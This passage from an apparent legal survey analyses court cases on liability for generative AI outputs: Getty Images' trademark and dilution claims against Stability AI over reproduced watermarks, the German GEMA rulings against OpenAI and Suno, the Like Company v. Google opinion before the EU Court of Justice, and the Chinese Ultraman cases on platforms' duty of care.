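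| Federal trademark dilution | Watermarks harm a famous name | Goes ahead |
| California unfair competition | Stability misleads Getty's customers and competes unfairly | Goes ahead |
| California trademark dilution | As under federal law | Goes ahead |

The dismissed claim required Getty to show that Stability knowingly supplied false ownership information and did so to assist or hide infringement. Thompson accepted that Stability, as alleged, knew about the watermarks. But she understood Getty to be alleging that they resulted from overfitting, which means training a model for too long on the same pictures. Such an accident is poor evidence that Stability intended to hide anything. Stability also pointed out that Getty had won with a similar argument in 2018, when another photo agency accused it of putting false credits on pictures and the court found that a largely automated process was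 responsible.

On trademark infringement, Stability argued that nobody would think a "premium" photo agency had sponsored pictures that Getty itself called "bizarre" and "grotesque". Getty replied that some of the watermarked pictures were attractive. Thompson noted that generated pictures compete with Getty's and that several users had reported watermarks. She wrote that viewers "might be confused to some extent", which was enough at this stage, before the court had considered any evidence.

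### What counts as dilution

If a company sold Kodak pianos, few buyers would think that the camera maker had built them. But the name "Kodak" would no longer point to one business, and dilution law lets the owner of a very famous mark prevent that. The federal statute, section 1125(c) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, does not require confusion, competition between the two businesses or actual economic injury. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2025) takes the elements from a Ninth Circuit decision about toy cars:

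1. The mark is famous and distinctive.
2. The defendant uses a mark in commerce.
3. That use began after the owner's mark became famous.
4. The use is likely to cause dilution, by blurring or by tarnishment.

Blurring means that people associate the defendant's mark with the famous one in a way that makes the famous one less distinctive. Tarnishment means that the association harms the famous mark's reputation.

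An owner who wins a dilution claim normally gets an injunction, but can get money only if the defendant wilfully set out to trade on the mark's recognition or harm its reputation. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) suggests that a company which learns of marks in its outputs and does too little about them may strengthen the infringement case against it. But that knowledge does not by itself show that the company wanted to profit from Getty's name, so Getty may struggle to get money for dilution.

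### Is Getty a household name?

Fame is probably the hardest element for Getty to prove. The general consuming public of the United States must widely recognise the mark as a sign of who supplies the goods. Congress tightened this rule in 2006 to exclude "niche" fame, which is fame limited to a particular trade or region. Courts consider advertising and publicity, sales, actual recognition and registration when deciding whether a mark is famous.

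Stability argued that Getty is known mainly to the media companies, advertising agencies and other businesses that buy its pictures. Getty claims about 708,000 customers a year, but that figure is worldwide. After a trial in 2015, a judge found that Pinterest was not famous enough despite its 25 million monthly American users. Stability AI's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2025) adds that the public may see a photograph Getty supplied without seeing Getty's name.

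Getty Images (2025) answered that people run 2.8 billion searches a year on its websites, or about 233 million a month. This comparison with Pinterest overstates Getty's public reach, because one picture editor can easily run dozens of searches in a morning. Newspaper credit lines may be better evidence, since ordinary readers see "Getty Images" printed under photographs, but Getty would still have to show that many of them remember the name.

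Thompson acknowledged that Getty had not alleged how many consumers recognise its name, but found that its allegations about its publicity, sales and registered trademarks made wide recognition plausible. Stability had conceded the equivalent point in England, where the standard is lower. A survey of the general public would be much stronger evidence. A studio whose famous logo appeared in the corner of a generated picture would have far less trouble showing wide recognition.

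### Does a model use the watermark as a mark?

Stability also argued that it had not used Getty's mark in commerce in the legal sense, because it had not put the watermark on its website, advertisements or subscription pages. It said the watermark appeared unpredictably in pictures made for individual users, who could not have seen it before requesting them. One user complained, "I didn't ask for that." Stability added that none of Getty's examples mentioned DreamStudio, its paid website, so they might have come from free copies of the model.

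Getty replied that free users see the service's outputs before deciding whether to pay, and that subscribers see them before deciding whether to renew. It also cited *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, in which a New York judge refused in November 2025 to dismiss publishers' trademark claims over AI-generated text that carried their names. According to Getty Images (2026), the judge held that showing the marks to free users was a use in commerce. Thompson mentioned Stability's objection but did not analyse it separately before letting the infringement claim proceed.

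Stability's lack of intent does not seem to be a good defense. If a clothing factory's faulty machine printed Nike's swoosh on every tenth shirt, the factory would still be selling shirts with Nike's mark.

A better argument for Stability is that dilution requires the defendant to use the mark as a brand for its own goods. In 2012 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected Ford's dilution claim against a printing company that had put Ford's logo on products for car dealers, because the printer was not using the logo to identify its own goods. An image generator that adds Disney's logo because the user typed "with the Disney logo" is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker when the user did not ask for the logo, because the printer's customers had asked for Ford's. Stability can still argue that it never presented Getty's name as its own brand, but courts disagree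 on how strictly to read this requirement.

### Parody and *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*

The statute exempts some uses of a famous mark from dilution liability, including news reporting and commentary, noncommercial use, and fair use. Fair use covers comparative advertising, as well as parody, criticism and comment aimed at the mark's owner or its products, but it does not apply when the defendant uses the mark to show who supplies the defendant's own goods.

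The Supreme Court considered these exclusions in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with the name "Bad Spaniels" and jokes about dog excrement on the label. The Ninth Circuit had held that the toy's humorous message made the use noncommercial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because VIP was using "Bad Spaniels" as its own trademark. If every parody counted as noncommercial, the limit Congress had put on the fair use exclusion would have little effect. The Court also held that the *Rogers* test, which had helped Tesla against Alcon, does not protect someone who uses another company's mark as a brand.

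Suppose a user mocks the clichés of stock photography by asking for a picture of smiling office workers ignoring a fire, with a Getty watermark. The user is commenting on Getty's products and isn't selling anything under Getty's name, so the exclusion should apply. The exclusion also covers "facilitation" of fair use, which should help the company that provides the generator.

The exclusions are much less useful to Stability when a watermark appears on a picture of a temple garden without the user asking for it, because the watermark does not comment on anything. Stability could argue that the picture is expression and therefore noncommercial, and *Jack Daniel's* may allow that argument if the watermark is not used as a brand. But Stability charges for some of these pictures, and the watermark is hardly part of what anyone wanted to express.

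### Can a garbled watermark blur a famous mark?

The statute lists six factors for blurring and lets courts consider others. Thompson has not applied them to Getty's watermark, so the right-hand column is only a guide to how the arguments might go.

| Factor | A distorted Getty watermark |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | High if the name is nearly readable, very low if only a grey smear remains |
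| Distinctiveness of the famous mark | Fairly high, because "Getty" does not describe pictures, though "Images" does |
| Whether the owner's use is substantially exclusive | Debatable, because the J. Paul Getty Museum also uses the name |
| Recognition of the famous mark | Depends on much the same evidence as fame |
| Intent to create an association | Weak, since Stability seems to have gained nothing from the watermarks |
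| Actual association | Good for clear examples, because some users recognised Getty's watermark |

Misspelling Getty's name may not protect Stability from a dilution claim. In a 2011 dispute over the stitching on jeans pockets, the Ninth Circuit held that such a claim does not require the two marks to be identical or nearly identical. Many people who know Getty would think of it if they saw "Getty imaiges" on a grey banner.

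Dilution requires an association with Getty that also weakens its name. Getty's best argument is probably that its watermark identifies pictures from its collection, and becomes less reliable if it also appears on synthetic ones. This argument needs more than a few examples. So far Getty has only alleged that the watermarks appear often, though it cites a December 2024 report that Stable Diffusion could still "very easily" produce them.

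### Offensive pictures

Poor or offensive images fit a tarnishment claim better. Getty alleges that its watermark has appeared on "bizarre" and "grotesque" images. Stability can more easily dispute confusion over such images, since viewers may doubt that Getty had anything to do with them. But tarnishment does not require confusion, and a legible watermark on a grotesque face could make Getty's name less appealing even to someone who knows that a computer generated the image.

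When the *Jack Daniel's* case returned to the trial court, the judge found in 2025 that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers but did tarnish the whiskey's reputation by associating it with excrement. Tarnishment is harder to show for Getty's watermark. The toy's joke depended on Jack Daniel's, whereas a viewer who sees a distorted hand under a broken watermark may think less of Stable Diffusion rather than Getty.

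Getty also alleges in its complaint that Stability's "capacity to incorporate" Getty's marks into pornographic or violent pictures dilutes those marks. Relying on "capacity" is a weakness because, although the statute lets a court act on likely harm, the defendant must already be using the mark. Getty will again need pictures that carry its marks.

### Ziff Davis and the name Mashable

Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and PCMag, brought a similar claim over text, alleging that OpenAI's models falsely attributed material to its publications. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), issued on December 15, 2025, dismissed part of the dilution claim and let the rest continue. Barry Sookman explains that the judge found adequate allegations of fame only for the Mashable mark.

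OpenAI had argued that Ziff Davis could show only that its brands were famous, not its trademarks. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that Stein relied partly on Mashable's millions of monthly users. That is hard to reconcile with the Pinterest ruling except by the stage of the case, since Pinterest had to prove its fame at trial, while Ziff Davis only had to make it plausible. *Journalistic Implications of AI* recounts that Stein had also let newspaper publishers pursue dilution claims against OpenAI.

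A false attribution in text could do more obvious damage than a watermark. If a chatbot invents a medical claim and credits it to Mashable, a reader may blame Mashable for the mistake. But a watermark looks more like a label on the product, while "According to Mashable" refers to the publication by name, which the fair use exclusion often permits when the reference is accurate.

These claims may never be decided on the evidence. By August 2026, plaintiffs in the combined OpenAI litigation had voluntarily dropped their dilution claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

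### *Dastar* and the limits of trademark law

Stability's broadest objection was that Getty was using trademark law to complain about copying. It relied on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own. Fox argued that this misled people about the origin of the videos. The Supreme Court held that "origin" refers to whoever produced the physical goods, which was Dastar. Otherwise trademark law could let Fox control a work that anyone was free to use under copyright law.

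Stability said the watermark was also part of the content its model had learned from Getty's photographs. Getty limited its false designation claim to the use of its name on pictures that were not substantially similar to its own, and left the similar ones to copyright law.

Thompson agreed that *Dastar* did not bar the claim. In *Dastar*, Fox had complained of "reverse passing off", which means selling someone else's work as your own. Getty complains of ordinary passing off, which means selling your own work under someone else's name. Her order defines ordinary passing off rather confusingly, but the result seems right, because the watermark can mislead people when it appears on a new picture, even if a model learned it from copyrighted photographs.

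Law professors Mark McKenna and Lucas Osborn, whom Stability quoted, would allow such claims only over labels outside a digital file. They warn that otherwise, even after the copyright in *Steamboat Willie* expires, Disney could argue that Mickey Mouse's appearance in the film misleads buyers about who made a copy. Their concern is reasonable, but their rule seems too strict for a photo agency that puts its label inside the picture. A court could instead ask whether viewers would take the mark for a label or for part of the scene.

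### Characters and logos with two kinds of protection

A character can have both copyright and trademark protection. Copyright covers the artist's original design for a limited time, while a trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it to identify goods or services. The copyright in *Steamboat Willie* expired in the United States at the start of 2024, but Disney uses a clip of that early Mickey as a logo to open its animated films. A generated picture of the 1928 Mickey steering a boat copies a design that anyone may now use. If someone put the same drawing on a film poster where a studio's logo normally goes, Disney could have a trademark claim.

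A recognisable character is a trademark only if the public also sees it as a sign of who supplies a product or service. In 2000 the Ninth Circuit rejected a trademark claim over a short clip of the Three Stooges that played on a television in another company's film. The clip's copyright had expired, and the comedians were just part of what the film showed. Elsa is likewise usually the subject of a generated picture that shows her singing in an ice castle, so Disney's claim would rest mainly on copyright. A trademark claim would be stronger if a toy seller used her face as its shop sign.

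Trademark law often protects logos that copyright does not. Copyright doesn't cover names, short phrases or very simple designs, so Getty probably has little copyright in its name on a grey banner. A detailed drawing of Disney's castle can be protected by both. If that castle appears in the corner of the Elsa picture, Disney could sue under copyright law for both drawings and under trademark law for the castle.

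### The road to trial

*Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives the timetable. The parties had until September 18, 2026, to exchange factual evidence and until October 19 to try mediation. The experts' replies to one another are due on December 18. On July 13, 2027, Thompson plans to hear motions that could end the case without a trial. If any claims remain, jury selection and trial will begin on January 18, 2028, and finish by February 9.

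## GEMA v. OpenAI and Like Company v. Google: liability for outputs in Europe

The two leading European Union cases on AI outputs both concern text. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a court in Munich ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics. *Like Company v. Google* is about a chatbot's summary of a news article. It has reached the EU's Court of Justice, where Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the judges, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026.

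These cases are still the closest authority in the EU on whether a company is liable for the images its generator makes. The same EU directive gives authors the right of reproduction over lyrics, photographs and drawings, and language models and image generators both store what they have learned in weights. A German appeals court has ruled on an AI-generated image, but in that case the photographer sued the user.

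### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA collects royalties in Germany for songwriters and music publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The prompts were simple questions, including one that asked for the chorus of "Atemlos" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). ChatGPT replied with large parts of the lyrics word for word.

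OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes. OpenAI argued that the models do not store specific text, only what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, found the matches too long and complex to be coincidence, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics.

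The court then held that the memorised lyrics were reproductions. EU law covers copying "by any means and in any form", and the court thought it was enough that someone could make the lyrics perceptible again with suitable tools. OpenAI had therefore copied the lyrics twice, once in the model and again in the answer. By answering anyone who asked, OpenAI had also made them available to the public, which falls under a separate right.

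OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of works unless their owners have opted out. The court accepted that this covers copies made to prepare training data. But it refused to apply the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a song is not analysing it and can harm the songwriter's ability to earn from it. Commentators disagree about how much training this leaves lawful. Meese reads the ruling as excluding the training of the model itself from the exception, while Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that training remains lawful as long as it doesn't lead to memorisation. If Open Future is right, a developer of an image generator would have a strong legal reason to remove duplicate pictures from its training data.

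OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible, since ChatGPT produces nothing until someone asks. The court answered that OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorised. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that a simple prompt does not transfer liability to the user. OpenAI's argument failed even though GEMA's prompts asked for the songs by name, which makes them more like the prompt "Elsa" than "ice queen".

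GEMA lost one claim, over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed to the songwriters. GEMA argued that the misattribution violated their personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and identity (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

The ruling is not final. In August 2026, Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) described it as under appeal, and the case is before Munich's higher regional court.

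### Is a memorised song a copy?

Several scholars have criticised the court's view of the model. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* examines whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the law professor Andres Guadamuz accepts that there was a reproduction but disagrees with some of the court's language about lyrics being "contained" in the model.

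The fact that people can't read model weights is a weak objection to treating them as copies, since people can't read the data in a JPEG either. A more serious objection is that a model's output varies. A music file plays the same song every time, but a model may produce a lyric in most attempts or in one of ten thousand. The court required only some probability of getting the work back, which leaves it unclear how low that probability can be. England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion's weights a week earlier, though Getty had not claimed that they stored its photographs.

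### A diffusion model in the same court

GEMA won a second case in Munich on July 31, 2026, against the American music generator Suno. This case is technically closer to image generation because Suno's system includes a diffusion model, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion but for sound (Munich Regional Court I, 2026).

GEMA's employees and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that lyrics affect which syllables fall on a strong beat, but that a composer could set the same words to completely different music. If the output still contained the original melody, the melody could only have come from the model.

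Suno objected that GEMA had provoked these results. GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", though only four times for "Mambo No. 5", and it showed the court the outputs in which the infringement was clearest. The court did not think that repeating a prompt counts as steering a model, which would mean using suggestive prompts to push it towards a particular result. That seems right for memorisation, since a model is very unlikely to produce a famous melody by chance in 176 attempts. However, the best of 176 outputs does not show how often an ordinary user would get the melody.

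On this reasoning, a picture of Elsa generated from her name alone would be better evidence of memorisation than one generated from a long description of her, because the description might count as steering the model.

The court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in its models in Germany and from delivering the infringing outputs. Suno trained the models in the United States, but German users reach them through servers in Germany, so the court could find a copy there. An image company that hosts its model in Germany could be liable in the same way if the model has memorised protected pictures. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the court again held the provider liable, not the user, and that this judgment isn't final either.

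### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a special pool, its dimensions and the worries of critics, none of which were in the article.

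Like Company sued under a newer EU right rather than for copyright infringement. The right lets press publishers control how internet services use their publications online. Google's Gemini chatbot can search the web and use the pages it finds to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

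In Szpunar's view, the publisher's right protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the chatbot can infringe the right of reproduction if it got the article by evading a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A paraphrase can meet this second test, according to Rijo, but Like Company's own example does not appear to.

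The right of making available to the public is a separate question, since a chatbot gives each answer to one person. Szpunar proposes that a provider generally infringes this right when the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable, to that same degree, in answers to questions about it, so a single such answer would probably not be enough.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows a 2021 Court of Justice ruling on when YouTube is liable for videos its users upload. He thinks Google seems to have suitable measures in place.

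This approach is more lenient toward careful companies than the Munich rulings, which based liability on the company's control over the model. It is also stricter than American law on careless companies, because a lack of filters is not enough for contributory liability after *Cox* but could be decisive under Szpunar's test. Midjourney's admission that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' characters could therefore count against it in Europe. A filter that rarely refuses anything, like Stability's in the tests by Hoag and colleagues, would probably not help a company much. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models also includes measures against infringing outputs.

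### The hypothetical part of the opinion

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the court not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discusses training and concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it, but he warns that on hypothetical matters he will sometimes express "a provisional view only".

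His discussion of the trained model is in this hypothetical part, so it offers limited support to either side in the argument over *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and the judges can decide Like Company's case without considering whether a model's weights contain copies.

Scholars had long complained about how the Hungarian court framed its questions. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, wrote that the questions confused a chatbot with a language model and a search engine, and training with the answers users receive. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best". After the hearing, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, criticised Szpunar for asking questions that seemed to blur the line between training and outputs, though the opinion treats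 the two separately.

Since then, the law professor Thibault Schrepel has attacked the opinion's economics. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 statements about the market for news, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar believes that publishers can negotiate from a strong position because they can block chatbots. But he also acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. Schrepel's objection seems sound, and it also applies to photographers, who may depend on image search for customers and can't easily refuse the same company's bots.

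The opinion does not bind the court, whose judges are still deliberating. They often follow such opinions, and the previous December they broadly followed Szpunar's in the case that set the EU's current test for infringement. Once they rule, the Hungarian court will have to apply their answer to the facts.

### Tables, shelves and the EU test

That case, *Mio and Konektra*, combined two disputes about furniture. A Swedish design company said the retailer Mio had copied its dining tables, and the maker of the USM Haller shelving system sued a company called konektra. On December 4, 2025, the CJEU held that courts must ask whether the later product reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner". Creative elements are those that reflect the author's free choices.

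The court also held that it is irrelevant whether two works create the same overall visual impression, because that test belongs to industrial design law, as codozasady.pl's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs* explains. The work's degree of originality doesn't matter either, once it qualifies for protection. Copying even a small part can be enough for infringement if that part reflects the author's choices, according to XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection*, but proving independent creation is a full defence.

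An American court would compare the works differently. The Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test uses "total concept and feel", which is close to the overall impression that the EU court rejected. EU law has no category of "thin" protection, but a plain photograph of a vodka bottle would still be hard to infringe in Europe because it contains few free choices that could be copied.

A German court applied the new test to an AI image on April 2, 2026. A photographer who sells underwater portraits of dogs had photographed a dog reaching for a red toy. Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo* explains that the owner of a dog school, who had once worked with the photographer, uploaded the picture to an AI program and put the comic-style result on a website. The photographer sought a preliminary injunction and lost twice, the second time in the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf.

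The appeal judges found that the comic had taken the photograph's subject, which anyone may use, but not its framing, perspective, lighting or sharpness, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate*. The ruling resembles the American decision about Michael Jordan's leap. Under it, a user can lawfully publish a picture made from someone else's photograph if the program replaces everything the photographer contributed. The dispute was over publishing the comic, so the ruling does not address Alcon's argument in California that the upload is itself a copy.

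### A picture of Elsa in the EU

Elsa's design should qualify for protection because her face, braid and gown reflect many free choices by Disney's artists. If a generated picture repeats that combination, it recognisably reproduces creative elements of the design, even when the scene is new or the picture as a whole feels nothing like *Frozen*.

Infringement is harder to judge when a picture makes people think of a character without copying much of the design. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a supermarket's adverts for a Pippi Longstocking carnival costume. It accepted that Pippi can be protected as a character, but found that using her red braids, freckles and a few other outward features was not enough to infringe, although everyone presumably recognised her. The new EU test likewise requires recognisable creative elements, not just a recognisable source. An AI-generated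 image of a blonde woman in a blue dress might therefore be lawful even if it reminds children of Elsa.

Unlike the United States, the EU has no general fair use defence, only a list of specific exceptions, one of which covers parody. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and be humorous or mocking, but need not be about that work. A picture of Elsa as a landlord who won't fix the heating might therefore be safer in Europe than in the United States, though a court must still balance the user's free expression against Disney's interests.

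Some of the reasoning about text applies to such pictures with little change. If lyrics memorised in a model are a copy, a memorised film poster should be one too. But a model that can draw Elsa in new scenes may have learned her design without storing any particular frame. A German court would have to decide whether the model can contain that design separately from any one picture. The Munich rulings do not directly settle this, because lyrics and melodies have a fixed sequence that a court can compare line by line.

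The reasons for holding the provider responsible apply at least as well to images. A user who asks for Elsa leaves the creative content to the model, as does one who asks for a song's chorus. Szpunar's requirement that copying be systematic could also fit characters, because image models often produce them recognisably when a prompt names them. The requirement fits much less well when a model very rarely reproduces a photograph.

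The main difference with Stable Diffusion is that it looks nothing up while it makes a picture, so Szpunar's first test, on live retrieval, does not apply. The test would become relevant if a service fetched a photograph from the web and used it as a reference for a new picture. The fetched copy might then infringe even if the new picture took only the photograph's subject.

His second test, whether a reader still needs the original article, may not transfer either. It suits a right meant to protect a publisher's investment in news. Someone who has seen a generated Elsa still has to watch *Frozen* to know the story, but under *Mio and Konektra* a copy can infringe without replacing the original. An illustrator who relies on ordinary copyright therefore has less to prove than Like Company, as long as the generated picture repeats the illustrator's own creative choices.

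## The Ultraman cases: the platform's duty of care in China

In 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou each ordered a company to pay damages over AI-generated pictures of Ultraman, a silver and red giant who first appeared on Japanese television in 1966 and is very popular in China. The claimant in both cases was Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA), which holds the exclusive Chinese licence from Ultraman's owner, Tsuburaya Productions. The defendant in the Guangzhou case ran an image generator that drew Ultraman when someone typed his name. The defendant in the Hangzhou case ran a platform where users had trained software to draw him.

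Each court asked whether the defendant company had met its duty of care, meaning the reasonable precautions it owed copyright owners. The Guangzhou court used this duty to decide whether the company should pay damages for its own infringement, while the Hangzhou court used it to decide whether the company was liable at all for what its users did.

### A borrowed model in Guangzhou

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website, called "Tab" in the judgment, with a chatbot and an image generator. The site sent each prompt to another company's model and showed the user the result, so the defendant was a provider but not a developer.

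In December 2023, SCLA found that a prompt asking for Ultraman produced images of him. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* describes two variations of the prompt, one asking for Ultraman with long hair and one for Ultraman as a cartoon. SCLA sued for 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ruled on February 8, less than a month after SCLA filed, and may have been the first court anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

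SCLA had to prove substantial similarity and access to the original. The court presumed access because anyone in China could watch Ultraman on the big streaming sites and the defendant offered no contrary evidence. In *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察*, a Japanese study of the judgment, 呉 (2025) asks whose access should count when the defendant did not train the model. The answer hardly matters for Ultraman, but it could for a little-known illustrator, because the website's operators may never have seen a drawing that the model's developer used in training.

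The court compared ten generated pictures with the design of Ultraman Tiga, one of the series' heroes. The first three closely matched his egg-shaped eyes, the line running from the crystal on his forehead to his mouth, and the V-shaped stripes on his chest, and the court held that they infringed the right of reproduction. The other seven kept some of those features but turned Ultraman into an illustration or combined him with other cartoon characters, so they infringed the right of adaptation. SCLA relied on specific artworks that Tsuburaya had registered, and the court could compare the designs directly, without a test like the American one for protected characters.

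SCLA also claimed infringement of the right to disseminate works online. In *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, Foerg (2024) reads the judgment as accepting this claim too, but KWM and 呉 report that the court declined to rule on it because the first two rights already covered the same conduct.

The defendant argued that the company behind the model was responsible. The court rejected this defence under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's main rules for such services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 22 defines a provider broadly enough to include a company that connects its service to someone else's model.

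That definition determines who must follow the AI rules, but it less obviously answers the copyright question of who made the picture. The Interim Measures are ambiguous on this point because they describe these companies as service providers but also give them the legal responsibilities of online content producers. Still, the result seems reasonable for Tab, whose users supplied only a name and received a finished design.

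### Three missing precautions

The court considered the company's fault when deciding whether it should pay damages. According to KWM, it found that the company had neglected three duties:

- **Complaints.** Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires a way for people to report problems, and Tab had none by the date of the trial.
- **Warnings.** Tab did not tell users to respect other people's rights. The court relied on Article 4 and reasoned that users may not understand the risk that a generated picture infringes copyright.
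- **Labels.** Tab did not mark its pictures as AI-generated, as Article 12 requires. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* explains that this duty applies when the public might otherwise be confused or mistake what it is seeing.

These precautions are only loosely connected to the infringement. A complaint channel helps after an owner has found a picture, and a label saying "AI-generated" doesn't make a copy of Ultraman lawful. A warning might discourage some users, but probably not someone who wants Ultraman on a phone screen. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, argue that the court's focus on the duty of care shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant. This made the case much easier for SCLA, which didn't have to trace the pictures through another company's training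 data.

The court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including SCLA's reasonable expenses. The evidence did not clearly establish SCLA's losses or the defendant's profits, so the court weighed Ultraman's fame, the limited reach of the service, the cost of collecting evidence and the defendant's efforts to block the pictures after SCLA sued. It also wrote that it would be unwise to "overburden" providers while the industry is young.

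The order to stop the infringement may matter more than the damages. The company had blocked the word "Ultraman", but at trial users could still generate him with related words such as "Tiga". According to Mondaq's *An AI company generated Ultraman pictures were found liable of copyright infringement*, the court required that normal use of prompts related to Ultraman no longer produce substantially similar pictures. The company has to achieve that result, and blocking a few more words may not be enough. It could check each picture before showing it, or switch to another model. It can't easily retrain a model that belongs to someone else, although retraining is one of the remedies in the Interim Measures.

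SCLA also asked for Ultraman to be removed from the training data. A rule quoted by the Chinese magazine 新民周刊 (2025) requires providers that train models to use data and base models from lawful sources. But the court refused the request because Tab's operator had not trained any model.

### Users who trained their own Ultraman

SCLA filed the Hangzhou case on February 20, 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, and again asked for 300,000 yuan. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* names the parties, using SCLA's Chinese name.

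Shuimu's platform let users make LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, which are small add-ons that change what a large image model draws. Training one leaves the large model's weights unchanged and adjusts a much smaller set of extra numbers, so an ordinary user can do it with a small collection of pictures.

According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which follows the court's own announcement, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose one of the platform's base models, adjusted some settings and trained the add-on. The user could then publish the add-on, and anyone else on the platform could combine it with a base model and type a prompt to get a picture that closely resembled Ultraman.

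Shuimu said that it used open-source models, supplied no training pictures and qualified for the "safe harbour" for online platforms. On September 25, 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that Shuimu had not infringed directly. SCLA's copyright claim concerned the right to disseminate works online, and there was no evidence that Shuimu had acted jointly with its users to put the pictures and add-ons online. The court also held that the platform did not necessarily have to review uploads in advance, and that it could be liable for assisting infringement only if it was at fault.

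### When a platform should have known

The court found Shuimu at fault because the company should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The court based this conclusion on four groups of facts.

Shuimu adapted open-source models for particular uses and sold the result directly to the public. The court expected such a company to understand what people did with its service better than someone who publishes general-purpose code. Shuimu earned money from memberships and points, and the court treated this income as a direct benefit from the platform's creative services, without tying it to Ultraman in particular. The company also rewarded users for publishing models and, according to Hogan Lovells, for sharing links and inviting friends.

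Ultraman is famous, and pictures of him appeared on the homepage, under a heading called "IP Works", and on the covers of the add-ons. A company can't easily claim that it overlooked a character it displayed so prominently. The owner of an obscure web comic would have a weaker argument and would probably have to notify the platform first.

The court thought that an ordinary generator's results are random and hard for a platform to foresee, whereas an Ultraman add-on reliably produces Ultraman, and each published add-on lets many more people make infringing pictures. The difference is one of degree, since general models also draw many famous characters fairly reliably when a prompt names them.

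Shuimu's user agreement said that it would not review what users uploaded or published. After SCLA sued, Shuimu blocked Ultraman material and began checking for intellectual property problems. This convinced the court that Shuimu could have acted earlier to prevent infringement.

The court ordered Shuimu to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering the add-ons and take effective measures against further infringement, but it refused to order the deletion of everything users had uploaded. Deleting an add-on is a convenient remedy because it leaves the base model intact. The court also awarded SCLA 30,000 yuan (about $4,200).

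American law would now treat this platform more gently on contributory liability, because after *Cox* even actual knowledge of users' infringement is not enough.

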